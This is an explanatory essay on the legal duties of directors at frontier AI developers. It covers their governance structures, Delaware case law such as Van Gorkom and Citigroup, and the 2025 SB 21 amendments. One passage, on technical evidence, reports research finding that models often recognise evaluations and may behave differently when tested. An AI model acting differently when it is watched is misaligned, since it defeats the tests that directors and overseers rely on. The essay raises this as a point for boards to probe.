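# The legal liability of directors of AI companies

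## What do directors owe, and to whom?

A company's directors are the members of its board, which holds final authority over its business. American law places fiduciary duties on each director, which are duties to act carefully and loyally when managing someone else's affairs. A director who breaches these duties may have to pay for the resulting loss personally, though courts rarely order this. Directors of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make or oversee decisions about training, testing and releasing systems that could hurt people who have never dealt with the company. Courts judge those decisions by rules developed for organizations such as railways, banks and hospital charities.

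### What a board does

Delaware's corporation statute puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board. Most boards leave daily management to the officers. They meet a few times a year, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets, large contracts and new shares, and oversee the officers. One person can be both officer and director. For example, Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and sits on its board. His sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board. Officers owe fiduciary duties too, but a director's duties come with the board seat and apply equally to the chief executive and to an outsider with a full-time job elsewhere.

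Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as mergers and amendments to the charter, the founding document a corporation files with its state. They cannot order the board to release a model or hold one back.

Meta, Facebook's owner and a frontier developer, went through all these steps in October 2026 to create a class of non-voting shares. A special committee of directors with no personal interest in the plan reviewed it and unanimously recommended it. The full board approved the charter amendment on October 19. The next day, seven holding companies tied to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, gave shareholder approval by written consent, without a meeting. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), they held about 56.1% of the votes, enough to approve the amendment on their own.

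Boards also assign ongoing tasks to committees. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop a model's release.

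### Why the state of incorporation matters

Founders create an American corporation by filing a charter in any state they choose. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts everywhere apply that state's law to disputes among the company, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the company has its offices. Meta's head office is in Menlo Park, California, but its *Form 8-K* (2026) gives Delaware as its state of incorporation. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, but the agreement leaves the fiduciary duties of OpenAI's directors to Delaware law.

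Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, which has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, and a large body of case law. Companies can later move to another state, as SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, did in 2024 when it left Delaware for Texas. SpaceX became a frontier developer in February 2026 by acquiring xAI, Musk's AI company (The Next Web, 2026). Texas law therefore governs the duties of the directors now responsible for xAI's models.

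A company's choice of where to incorporate determines only which state's law governs its internal affairs. If a Delaware company's product injures someone in California, California's injury law will usually apply. California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets in the state, even when the nonprofit that holds them is chartered elsewhere, which is how that office came to negotiate with OpenAI.

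### Care and loyalty

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. It is more about how directors decide than what they decide. A board voting on the release of a model should have the safety test results, time to read them and a chance to question the people who ran the tests. Directors who do this have taken care, even if the release goes badly. Delaware courts begin with the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and for the company. They find a breach of this duty only where directors showed gross negligence, which is carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake.

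The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the organisation and not for themselves. The plainest conflicts are financial. A director who owns part of a chip supplier, for example, has a reason to favour it when the board awards a contract, and ought to disclose the interest and leave the vote to colleagues. Some charters contain precautions of this kind. Before Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, its charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote when the board tied. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) interprets the charter as making an exception for matters in which he had a conflict of interest.

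A director can also be disloyal without profiting from it. A director who knowingly lets the company break the law, or who deliberately ignores a known duty to act, is acting in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that good faith is part of loyalty, so such a director breaches the duty of loyalty. This matters because a Delaware company's charter can free its directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

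### To whom the duties run

In an ordinary business corporation, such as Meta or Google's parent Alphabet, directors owe both duties to the corporation and its shareholders. They owe no fiduciary duties to employees, customers or the general public. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they thought him the wrong person to police public debate, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. This slightly overstates the constraint, since Delaware courts have let boards turn down a high bid when the directors honestly believed that the company was worth more. But the reason for refusing has to concern value to the shareholders, and doubts about how the buyer would police public debate do not. An ordinary board can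 likewise spend heavily on safety if it can connect the spending to the company's long-term interests.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's for-profit arm. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share offering, the benefit named in its charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Few listed companies take this form, and those that do, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. Although directors must consider outsiders' interests, under Delaware's statute they owe no duty to an outsider on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's board must consider the interests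 of someone harmed by a model, but that person cannot sue the directors for failing to consider them properly.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute profits to the people who control it. Its directors owe care and loyalty to the organisation and its purpose. The California memorandum states that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owes fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so the beneficiaries are nominally everyone. Hardly any of them could sue, and enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general.

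OpenAI combines two of these forms, and largely the same people sit on both boards. When it restructured in October 2025, it put every director of the Foundation on the board of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The other directors owe one set of duties to a charity and another to a company with outside investors. These duties can conflict in ordinary business. Under the memorandum, the Group must supply the Foundation with reasonable staff, technology and services free of charge. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and most of its members are also directors of the Group.

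To address this difficulty, California's attorney general required annual training for directors who sit on both boards on the duties they owe to each. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the Group's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board.

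### Who chooses the directors

| Developer | Legal form | State of incorporation | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit corporation | Delaware | Its own sitting directors |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the vote in the co-founders' hands |
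| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Shareholders; the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the ten-vote shares |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Shareholders; Zuckerberg's holding companies had about 56.1% of the votes in October 2026 |
| SpaceX, with the former xAI | Ordinary corporation | Texas | Shareholders; Musk controls the election of the whole board under the terms of the June 2026 prospectus |

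Ordinary investors cannot choose the board of any of the six companies against the wishes of whoever controls the company, though the means of control differ. The Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. But according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a special class of shares lets the Foundation appoint every director of the Group and replace any of them at any time. No one outside the Foundation elects its directors.

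Anthropic's arrangement is newer and more complex. Before the offering, its board had seven seats. Holders of common shares filled two, investors with preferred shares filled one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees who choose their own successors, had the right to fill four. The Trust kept its majority after the offering. For the remaining seats, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote and no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the co-founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. From then on, directors will serve staggered three-year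 terms, so outsiders would need more than one election to replace most of the board.

SpaceX's share structure protects its founder, Elon Musk, in two ways. First, SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) offered the public shares with one vote each, while Class B shares, most of which Musk owns, carry ten. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the share offering, according to figures in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Second, CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in a letter to the company that Class B holders would elect 51% of the directors by themselves for as long as a single Class B share exists.

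A director's duties do not depend on who controls the director's election. A director whom the Trust elects to Anthropic's board owes the same duties, to the same company and shareholders, as one whom the co-founders elect. Likewise, a SpaceX director whom Musk can remove at will owes the same duties to SpaceX and its shareholders as any other director would. Control over elections affects whether directors keep their seats, and in a lawsuit it can affect whether a judge believes that they were independent.

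### When the company pays and when a director pays

If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice and the user is badly hurt, the user can sue the company for negligence or under product liability law. If the claim succeeds, the company pays the damages. The directors are not personally liable merely because they are directors, since they owe their fiduciary duties to the company, not to the user.

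The payment may raise a second question, which is whether the directors caused the company this loss by breaching their duties to it. An engineer's ordinary carelessness can be enough to make the company liable to the user, but directors are liable to the company only if they were at least grossly negligent, and often only if they acted in bad faith. So a company can owe an injured person a great deal while its directors owe nothing to anyone. A director can also be liable to the company when no outsider is harmed, as when they steer a contract to a firm they secretly own.

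Directors who personally take part in a wrong are an exception. They are liable directly to the injured person, alongside the company. If a director tells a hospital that a model passed a safety test, knowing that it failed, and patients are harmed because the hospital relied on that statement, the patients can have claims against the director as well as the company. Attending the meeting where the board approved the product is generally not enough to make a director liable. The person suing has to show that the director committed the wrong, ordered it or knowingly joined in it.

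Claims for breach of fiduciary duty belong to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. Directors seldom vote to sue themselves. The law's answer is the derivative suit, a suit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company:

1. An AI company pays $300 million to people whom its model has injured.
2. The owner of 100 shares sues the directors on the company's behalf, alleging that they knew of the danger and in bad faith did nothing.
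3. If the suit succeeds, the directors owe damages to the company, and the shareholder gains only through the value of the 100 shares.

A shareholder who has suffered a separate injury, for instance by buying shares because of a false statement, sues directly and keeps the damages. In a derivative suit, the shareholder must usually first ask the board to act, or persuade the court that asking would be futile because too many directors could not judge the request impartially. The right to sue comes with owning shares and does not depend on having the votes to win an election. It is therefore of some use to shareholders at a company like Anthropic, which, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, warned buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

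## How well informed must a board be before it decides?

Delaware courts judge a board's care by what the directors knew when they voted. Before voting, directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them. "Material" means important enough to bear on the decision, and "reasonably available" means that directors need not wait for research that nobody has done. A board that doesn't inform itself can breach the duty of care even if the deal it approves looks like a bargain.

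In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the leading case on the duty of care, the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased out railway cars, grossly negligent. They had taken about two hours to approve the company's sale at 48% above the market price.

### The sale of Trans Union

Trans Union had plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use up its tax credits. In September 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was approaching retirement, began to think about selling the company. He settled on a price of $55 a share, or $690 million, without working out what the company was worth. He had only asked its controller whether a buyer who borrowed most of that sum could repay the loans from Trans Union's cash flow within about five years. He proposed the price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed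 to it and demanded the board's answer by Sunday, September 21.

Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on the Saturday and told almost nobody its purpose. An hour before the meeting, he described the offer to his senior managers, and nearly all of them opposed it. Nine of the ten directors then heard him speak for twenty minutes. They had no written summary of the terms, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late to study. Van Gorkom did not tell them that he had proposed the price himself, or how he had reached it. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, told the board that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, but that his department's rough studies were not a valuation. A lawyer advised the directors that shareholders might sue them if they refused the offer, and that the law did not require an outside opinion on the price. They approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed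 the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

The trial judge ruled for the directors, but the Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. The majority saw the lack of a valuation as the central failure. The $55 offer was far above the last closing price of about $37, but that did not show it was fair, because the directors themselves believed that the market undervalued the company. The majority accepted that a study by the company's own staff could be enough, without an investment bank's opinion. But nobody asked Romans for such a study, although about 36 hours remained before the deadline, or asked him why he had put $55 at the bottom of his range.

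The directors replied that the market had since tested the price, because Trans Union had stayed open to better offers for months and no firm offer had survived. The majority thought this test nearly worthless. The original agreement barred the company from seeking other bids. In October the board approved amendments meant to lift that bar, again without seeing the text, but they made a rival bid harder to accept. The investment firm KKR offered $60 a share in December but withdrew within hours. General Electric's credit arm was willing to pay $2 to $5 a share more than Pritzker but needed another 60 to 90 days, which Pritzker refused.

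By January 1981 the directors had learned all the facts, but they could no longer back out without risking a suit from Pritzker for breach of contract. A board can use late information to correct a careless decision only while it is still free to change its mind. This could matter a great deal to an AI company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. If its directors first read the risk report a month after publication, they cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

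The shareholders had approved the sale, but the court's majority gave their vote no effect because the board had not told them that it lacked a valuation. The majority sent the case back for a judge to determine the shares' fair value on the day of the board's vote. The directors would owe any amount above $55 a share. The shareholders suing held about 12.7 million shares, so each dollar above $55 would have cost the directors about $12.7 million.

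### The dissents

Justice McNeilly, dissenting, called the majority's reasoning a "comedy of errors". The five directors who worked for Trans Union had spent a combined 116 years there. The five outside directors had a combined 78 years' experience as chief executives, and one had taken part in more than thirty takeovers. In July the board had reviewed a five-year forecast, and in August it had seen an 18-month consultants' study of every subsidiary. McNeilly thought directors with this background could make an informed judgment on the spot. Justice Christie also dissented, writing briefly that the evidence supported the trial judge.

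The majority answered that nobody had mentioned the forecast or the consultants' study at the meeting, and that neither document put a value on the company. The majority had the better argument on this point. Experience helps directors see what is missing from a presentation, but it does not supply the missing facts. A board of eminent AI researchers would know which tests to ask about before a release, but it would still have to see the results to know how a new model had performed.

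McNeilly is more persuasive on whether the directors were careless enough to be liable. He accepted the majority's statement of the law and disagreed only about how it applied to these facts.

### How careless is grossly negligent?

Ordinary negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A breach of the duty of care requires gross negligence, which is far worse. The majority in *Van Gorkom* drew on older Delaware decisions in which courts asked whether directors had reached "an unintelligent and unadvised judgment", or had acted recklessly and outside the bounds of reason.

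Suppose directors read a summary of a model's safety tests and miss a footnote saying that the testers used an earlier version. A more careful director might have caught it, but missing it is probably ordinary negligence at worst. If they instead approve the model's release without asking whether anyone has tested it at all, a court could well call that gross negligence.

Many cases will fall between these two, and judges can disagree about them. Of the six judges who ruled on the Trans Union sale, three found gross negligence, while the trial judge and the two dissenters did not.

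According to Macey and Miller's *Trans Union Reconsidered*, the decision dismayed corporate lawyers because directors could be liable even after obtaining a premium of about 50% for their shareholders. Delaware's legislature soon allowed companies to adopt exculpation clauses, which free directors from paying damages for carelessness. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* says that *Van Gorkom* is the only case in which Delaware's courts have imposed damages on disinterested directors for breaching the duty of care, and that they would be unlikely to do so on the same facts today. The decision is therefore more useful for learning how a board should prepare than for estimating what its directors are likely to pay.

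### Relying on officers and experts

Directors cannot run safety tests or audit the accounts themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on an outside adviser if they reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. Good faith is the most important of these conditions and the trickiest to apply, according to *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

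Directors' reliance on committees works differently at different AI companies. Anthropic's committee on safety and risk belongs to Anthropic's own board, so the other directors can rely on its reports. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so directors of the for-profit company who rely on it would probably have to treat its members as outside experts.

In 1985 the section was narrower. It covered officers' reports, accountants, appraisers and the company's books, but not legal advice or officers' "statements". A board that relies on a spoken briefing therefore has a stronger argument today than Trans Union's directors had. The current wording might not have saved them, however, because the majority objected mainly to the substance of the briefings and accepted that a report could be informal. It rejected Van Gorkom's presentation because he was describing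 an agreement he had not read, and Romans' statement because his studies were about whether a buyer could finance the purchase, not what the company was worth. A few questions to either man would have exposed these gaps. A report has to address the matter the board is deciding, and it has to deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance".

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed the ways in which a shareholder can defeat a claim of reliance on an expert. The shareholder can show that:

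- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert;
- they did not rely in good faith;
- they had no reasonable belief that the advice was within the expert's competence;
- the company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were to blame;
- they overlooked something so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised; or
- the decision amounted to waste or fraud.

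Lawyers also disagree about directors with a personal stake in the decision. Uebler, in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law*, argues that they too should have a complete defence if they reasonably relied on expert advice in good faith. The statute makes no exception for them. Others respond that a conflicted director may prefer convenient advice, and that good advice on whether a deal is lawful does not make its price fair. Directors of AI companies often hold valuable shares, so a dispute over a release that raised the share price could test this point.

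### Why Disney's directors won

*Brehm* was an early stage of a long dispute over Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood agent whom Disney hired as its president in 1995. Disney dismissed him after about 14 months with a severance payout of roughly $130 million, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2006). Shareholders claimed that the directors had been careless in agreeing to his contract and in letting him go on those terms. Cadwalader's *The Disney Decision* (2005) reports that the Court of Chancery found for the directors after a 37-day trial, although their conduct fell "significantly short" of best practice. The shareholders appealed and lost in the Delaware Supreme Court in 2006 (*In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*).

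Disney's compensation committee had considered the contract at a one-hour meeting that also covered other business. The Supreme Court wrote that, ideally, every member would have had a spreadsheet, prepared with an expert's help, showing what Ovitz would receive in each foreseeable situation. The members had only a summary of the main terms. But they knew that Ovitz was giving up a very large income, that he wanted protection if the job went wrong, and that dismissing him early would be expensive. Unlike Trans Union's board, they had the important facts, though in an inconvenient form.

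The dismissal was even less formal. The chief executive, Michael Eisner, asked the general counsel, Sanford Litvack, whether Ovitz had done anything that would let Disney dismiss him without the payout. Litvack reviewed the contract and the facts, consulted two other company lawyers and said no. He sought no outside opinion because he thought the answer obvious. The board never met to vote on the dismissal, and most directors trusted the two men. The trial judge criticised the lack of documents but found that Eisner and Litvack had made a real effort to find grounds to avoid the payout.

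He also accepted Litvack's view that Eisner could dismiss Ovitz without a board vote. A board that dismisses an executive itself, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did with Sam Altman in 2023, has to inform itself before it votes, and so does a board that votes on a model release. If a company's rules leave releases to its officers, the directors may make no decision for a court to examine, and a shareholder would have to argue that they failed to oversee the officers.

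### A hypothetical: two boards release the same model

Two Delaware companies are about to release identical models. Each company's safety team warns in a written report that in 3 of 20 trials the model broke into a copy of software that many hospitals use. Both teams recommend waiting a month to improve the safeguards.

At the first company, the chief executive has not read the report. He tells the board that the safety team has "done its work" and that a competitor will launch on Monday. The directors ask no questions, see no documents and approve the release in ten minutes.

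The directors of the second company receive the report four days before they meet. They hear from an outside evaluator, who repeated the trials and thinks a new filter would stop most attacks. One director asks what "most" means, and the evaluator says about nine in ten. The head of the safety team still wants to wait. The directors discuss the disagreement, require daily monitoring and approve the release. The minutes record their questions and reasons.

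Criminals then use both models to shut down hospitals, and each company pays $400 million in settlements. A shareholder of each company brings a derivative suit.

The second board should win because it had the material information, chose a qualified evaluator and considered the main objection. A judge might think the release foolish, but the duty of care does not require directors to follow the most cautious adviser. The minutes matter because they show what the directors knew when they voted. Trans Union's directors said years later that they had attached conditions to their approval, but the court found no record of them in the minutes.

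The first board is much like Trans Union's. Its directors relied on a man who had not read the document he was vouching for, and his remark did not say what the tests had found. They could have asked for the report. The directors would point out that section 141(e) now covers an officer's statements and that Disney's board also trusted its chief executive. But Litvack had studied the question before he answered it, and a competitor's launch on Monday did not require the board to vote in ten minutes. A finding of gross negligence is likely but not certain.

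Even then, the directors might not have to pay damages. A breach removes the presumption in their favour, so they would have to prove that the decision was fair to the company. They could cite the second board's vote as evidence that informed directors would have released the model too. An exculpation clause in the charter would probably protect them from damages in any case.

The result would change if the chief executive had read the report and lied about it. Directors who had no reason to doubt a specific, plausible account of the tests would have a good defence, and the chief executive would be the obvious person to sue.

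### When the evidence is technical, disputed or produced by AI

Directors need to know what a safety team's tests measured, though they do not need to be able to check the statistics. Romans' studies produced real numbers, but they addressed a different question from the one before the board, and a board could make the same mistake with AI tests in many ways. A test of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests does not show what the same model will do as an agent with access to a company's network. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones. A director who knows this should ask whether the testers checked for signs that the model recognised the test.

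When experts disagree, directors may choose between them. They are at greater risk if they fail to ask and so never learn of the disagreement. Trans Union's managers had objected to the price an hour before the board met, and the majority thought that Romans would have passed on their view if a director had questioned him. A board can reduce this risk by hearing from the safety team directly rather than through the chief executive. The choice of outside evaluator also matters, because even a competent one may be unable to support a conclusion about the final model after two days with an unfinished version.

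Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on officers, employees, committees and "any other person" with suitable expertise, but it does not mention AI. "Any other person" can include a consulting firm, but an AI system is not a person in law, so a board probably cannot treat one as its expert. It is safer for directors to rely on a person who has used AI. If the head of safety uses a model to analyse test results, checks the analysis and presents it to the board, the directors are relying on an officer's report. If a director privately asks a chatbot whether a release is safe, there is no such report, because nobody has presented anything to the company. The chatbot's answer might still help to show that the director tried to become informed.

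A director who read only a chatbot's one-page summary of a 200-page risk report could hardly claim to have relied on the full report if the summary left out the hospital trials. A single lapse of this kind would probably be ordinary negligence, but a whole board that read only summaries would be harder to defend. If a developer uses a model to grade safety tests of that model or a closely related one, the grader may share the weaknesses it is meant to find. To rely on the grades in good faith, directors would then seem to need to ask whether people had checked a sample of them.

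AI could also raise the standard of preparation expected of directors. They must consider information that is reasonably available, and what is reasonably available depends partly on how long it takes to produce. The majority in *Van Gorkom* criticised the board for not asking whether the finance staff could complete a study in 36 hours. If an AI system can produce a usable first draft of such a study in one hour, a director will find it harder to argue that there was no time.

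## When will a court decline to second-guess a board?

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest can make a decision that ruins their company without being liable to it. The rule's standard wording comes from *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), where the Delaware Supreme Court called it a presumption that directors "acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company's interests.

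*Aronson v. Lewis* concerned Meyers Parking System, whose founder, Leon Fink, was 75 and owned 47% of the shares. The board gave him a five-year employment contract with a bonus tied to profits, followed by a well-paid consultancy. The company had to keep paying him even if he became unable to work. A shareholder complained that Fink had personally chosen every director, but lost because he had alleged no facts showing that Fink controlled how they voted. Open Casebook's *Aronson v. Lewis* traces the presumption in the board's favor to the board's statutory authority to manage the company, so a judge who replaced the board's choice, even with a better one, would be doing the directors' job.

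### How a case proceeds

Suppose the board of a Delaware AI company spends $30 billion on training a model that turns out no better than the last one. The share price halves, and a shareholder brings a derivative suit.

1. The judge starts from the presumption, so the directors do not have to prove anything.
2. The shareholder must allege specific facts that contradict the presumption. Examples would be that the directors never saw a cost estimate, that most of them owned shares in the chip supplier, or that they knew the project was illegal. The size of the loss is not enough.
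3. If the shareholder has no such facts, the judge asks only whether the decision had some rational business purpose and whether it amounted to waste. Many suits end here, before any director has testified.
4. If the shareholder does have such facts and proves them at trial, the presumption falls away. The directors must then prove that the decision was fair to the company.

Waste is an exchange so one-sided that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company received adequate value. Paying $30 billion for a failed training run is not waste, because the company received the computing it paid for and had a plausible reason to want it. Disney's shareholders also alleged waste over Michael Ovitz's severance. They lost because his contract required the payout and the board had agreed to the contract for a rational purpose, to recruit him.

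Directors ought to do more than a court will make them do, so a judgment in their favour doesn't show that they governed well. Suppose delaying a release by one week would cost $5 million and remove most of a known danger, and the board refuses. If the directors understood the choice and honestly preferred to launch, a judge will not ask whether they were foolish. They may well have been, and their colleagues, shareholders and the public can fairly criticise them for it.

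### Citigroup and the lawful disaster

Citigroup, one of America's largest banks, disclosed in November 2007 that it had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, home loans to risky borrowers. A year later it needed a government rescue. Shareholders sued the directors on the bank's behalf, arguing that the board had ignored obvious signs of trouble in the housing market.

Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed almost all of *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). The shareholders had framed the case as an oversight claim, which alleges that directors in bad faith failed to set up or heed a system for reporting problems. Chandler thought they were really trying to hold directors liable for business decisions that "in hindsight, turned out poorly" (quoted in Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach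 of Fiduciary Duty*, 2009). The warning signs they listed were mostly public reports that the mortgage market was getting worse, which did not show that the directors knew of any wrongdoing or had stopped trying to do their job.

Chandler's reasoning depends on the difference between a bad decision and bad luck. A bank can judge a risk correctly and still suffer an unlikely loss, or it can misjudge the risk badly, and the loss looks the same afterwards. Directors would stop taking risks if they had to pay whenever a court thought they had misjudged one. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) highlighted Chandler's view that such liability would cripple directors. Perkins Coie's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009) summarises the holding as a refusal to make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future.

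Chandler dismissed the claims over the mortgage losses but let the shareholders pursue one claim, that the board had wasted corporate assets by approving a $68 million package for the departing chief executive, Charles Prince.

Two Delaware lawyers, Gentile and Christensen (2009), point out that the decision accepted for the first time that directors have a duty to oversee business risk, but made it extraordinarily difficult to win a case on that basis. Illegal conduct is different because, as Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* notes, directors must still monitor the company for misconduct and lawbreaking.

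An AI company's directors can be in much the same position as Citigroup's. If their safety team reports a 5% chance that a new model will fail in some expensive way, and they discuss the report and lawfully release the model, they have accepted a business risk. The report is more specific than anything Citigroup's shareholders could cite, and it would help prove that the directors knew of the danger. But the business judgment rule protects directors who knowingly take a lawful risk for the company's benefit. They would lose that protection if they knew a statute forbade the release, even if they expected the profits to exceed the fine.

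### What removes the protection

Directors lose the presumption if they prepare for a decision with gross negligence, as Trans Union's directors did, or act in bad faith. In practice, conflicts of interest matter most. A director has a conflict when they stand on both sides of a deal, gain something from it that other shareholders don't, or depend on someone who does. Owning the company's shares is not usually a conflict, because the director gains and loses along with the other shareholders. If one director out of nine has a conflict, the other eight usually keep their protection as long as that director discloses the interest and stays out of the decision. The board is likely to lose the presumption when most of its members have a conflict, or when the other party to the deal controls the company.

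Courts then apply entire fairness, the strictest form of review. The defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. On process, the judge looks at who proposed the deal and chose its timing, how hard the two sides bargained, and what the directors and shareholders knew when they approved it. On price, the judge hears valuation experts and decides what the company should have paid or received.

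Musk has been through this review twice, with different results. In 2016 Tesla, the electric car maker he runs, bought SolarCity, a solar panel company in which he was the largest shareholder, for $2.6 billion. The trial judge found that Musk had been too involved in the process but that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling, as Teslarati reported. Strong evidence that the price was fair can make up for a flawed process, because judges weigh the two together.

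The other case concerned the pay package, eventually worth about $56 billion, that Tesla's board granted Musk in 2018. He held only 21.9% of the votes, but the Court of Chancery found that he controlled the company for this deal because of his roles and his influence over the directors. Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* reports that the court found no evidence of adversarial bargaining over the size of the grant. The Court of Chancery cancelled the package in 2024. The Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. According to the law firm Morris James, the justices wrote that they had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty, and left that question open.

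### The 2025 amendments

Both cases lasted for years, and controlling shareholders complained that Delaware had become unpredictable. The Delaware Supreme Court added to the complaints in 2024 when it held in *Match Group* that a company dealing with its controlling shareholder could regain the business judgment rule only if an independent committee and the other shareholders both approved the deal. Musk had meanwhile moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas, and Meta was reportedly considering leaving Delaware too.

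In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which rewrote section 144 of the corporation statute. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Top Court Weighs Controversial Corporate Overhaul* lists private equity lobbyists, corporate defence lawyers and the state's political establishment among the bill's backers, and pension funds, shareholders' lawyers and scholars among its opponents.

The amendments create safe harbours, which are procedures that protect a conflicted deal if the company follows them. Most deals with a controlling shareholder now need only one approval for this protection, either from a committee of disinterested directors with the power to negotiate and to refuse, or from a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. A deal in which the controller buys out the public shareholders still needs both. The people approving must know the material facts,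 and directors who approve must act in good faith and without gross negligence. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), meeting these conditions protects the company's directors, officers and controlling shareholder from damages and from court orders against the deal.

SB 21 also narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder. A shareholder with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board now counts as controlling only if they have at least a third of the votes and managerial power over the company. Musk's 21.9% would no longer be enough, however much influence he had over the board.

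| Situation | What the court asks | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed board with no conflict | Did the decision have a rational purpose, and was it waste? | The shareholder |
| Grossly uninformed board with no conflict | Was the decision fair to the company? | The directors |
| Conflicted deal that met SB 21's conditions | Did the approval really meet them? | Usually the shareholder, in attacking the approval |
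| Conflicted deal that did not meet them | Were the process and the price fair? | The conflicted defendants |

A shareholder, Thomas Rutledge, soon challenged the law in a suit over Clearway Energy's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. He argued that the safe harbours unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's historic powers, and that applying them to past deals destroyed claims that shareholders already had. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) reports that the decision was unanimous. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026) reports that Rutledge's underlying claims about the purchase continue in the Court of Chancery.

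Meta's plan to issue non-voting shares will be an early test of whether a court will defer to an AI developer's board. Zuckerberg controls Meta by any definition, and investors have sued even though the special committee recommended the plan. The investors say it would let him sell billions of dollars of shares without giving up control, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. The Court of Chancery has set a hearing for January 2027. The court has blocked a comparable plan at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, but cleared the way for Cloudflare to seek immediate review, Law360 reports. Meta, then called Facebook, abandoned a similar plan in 2017, days before a trial.

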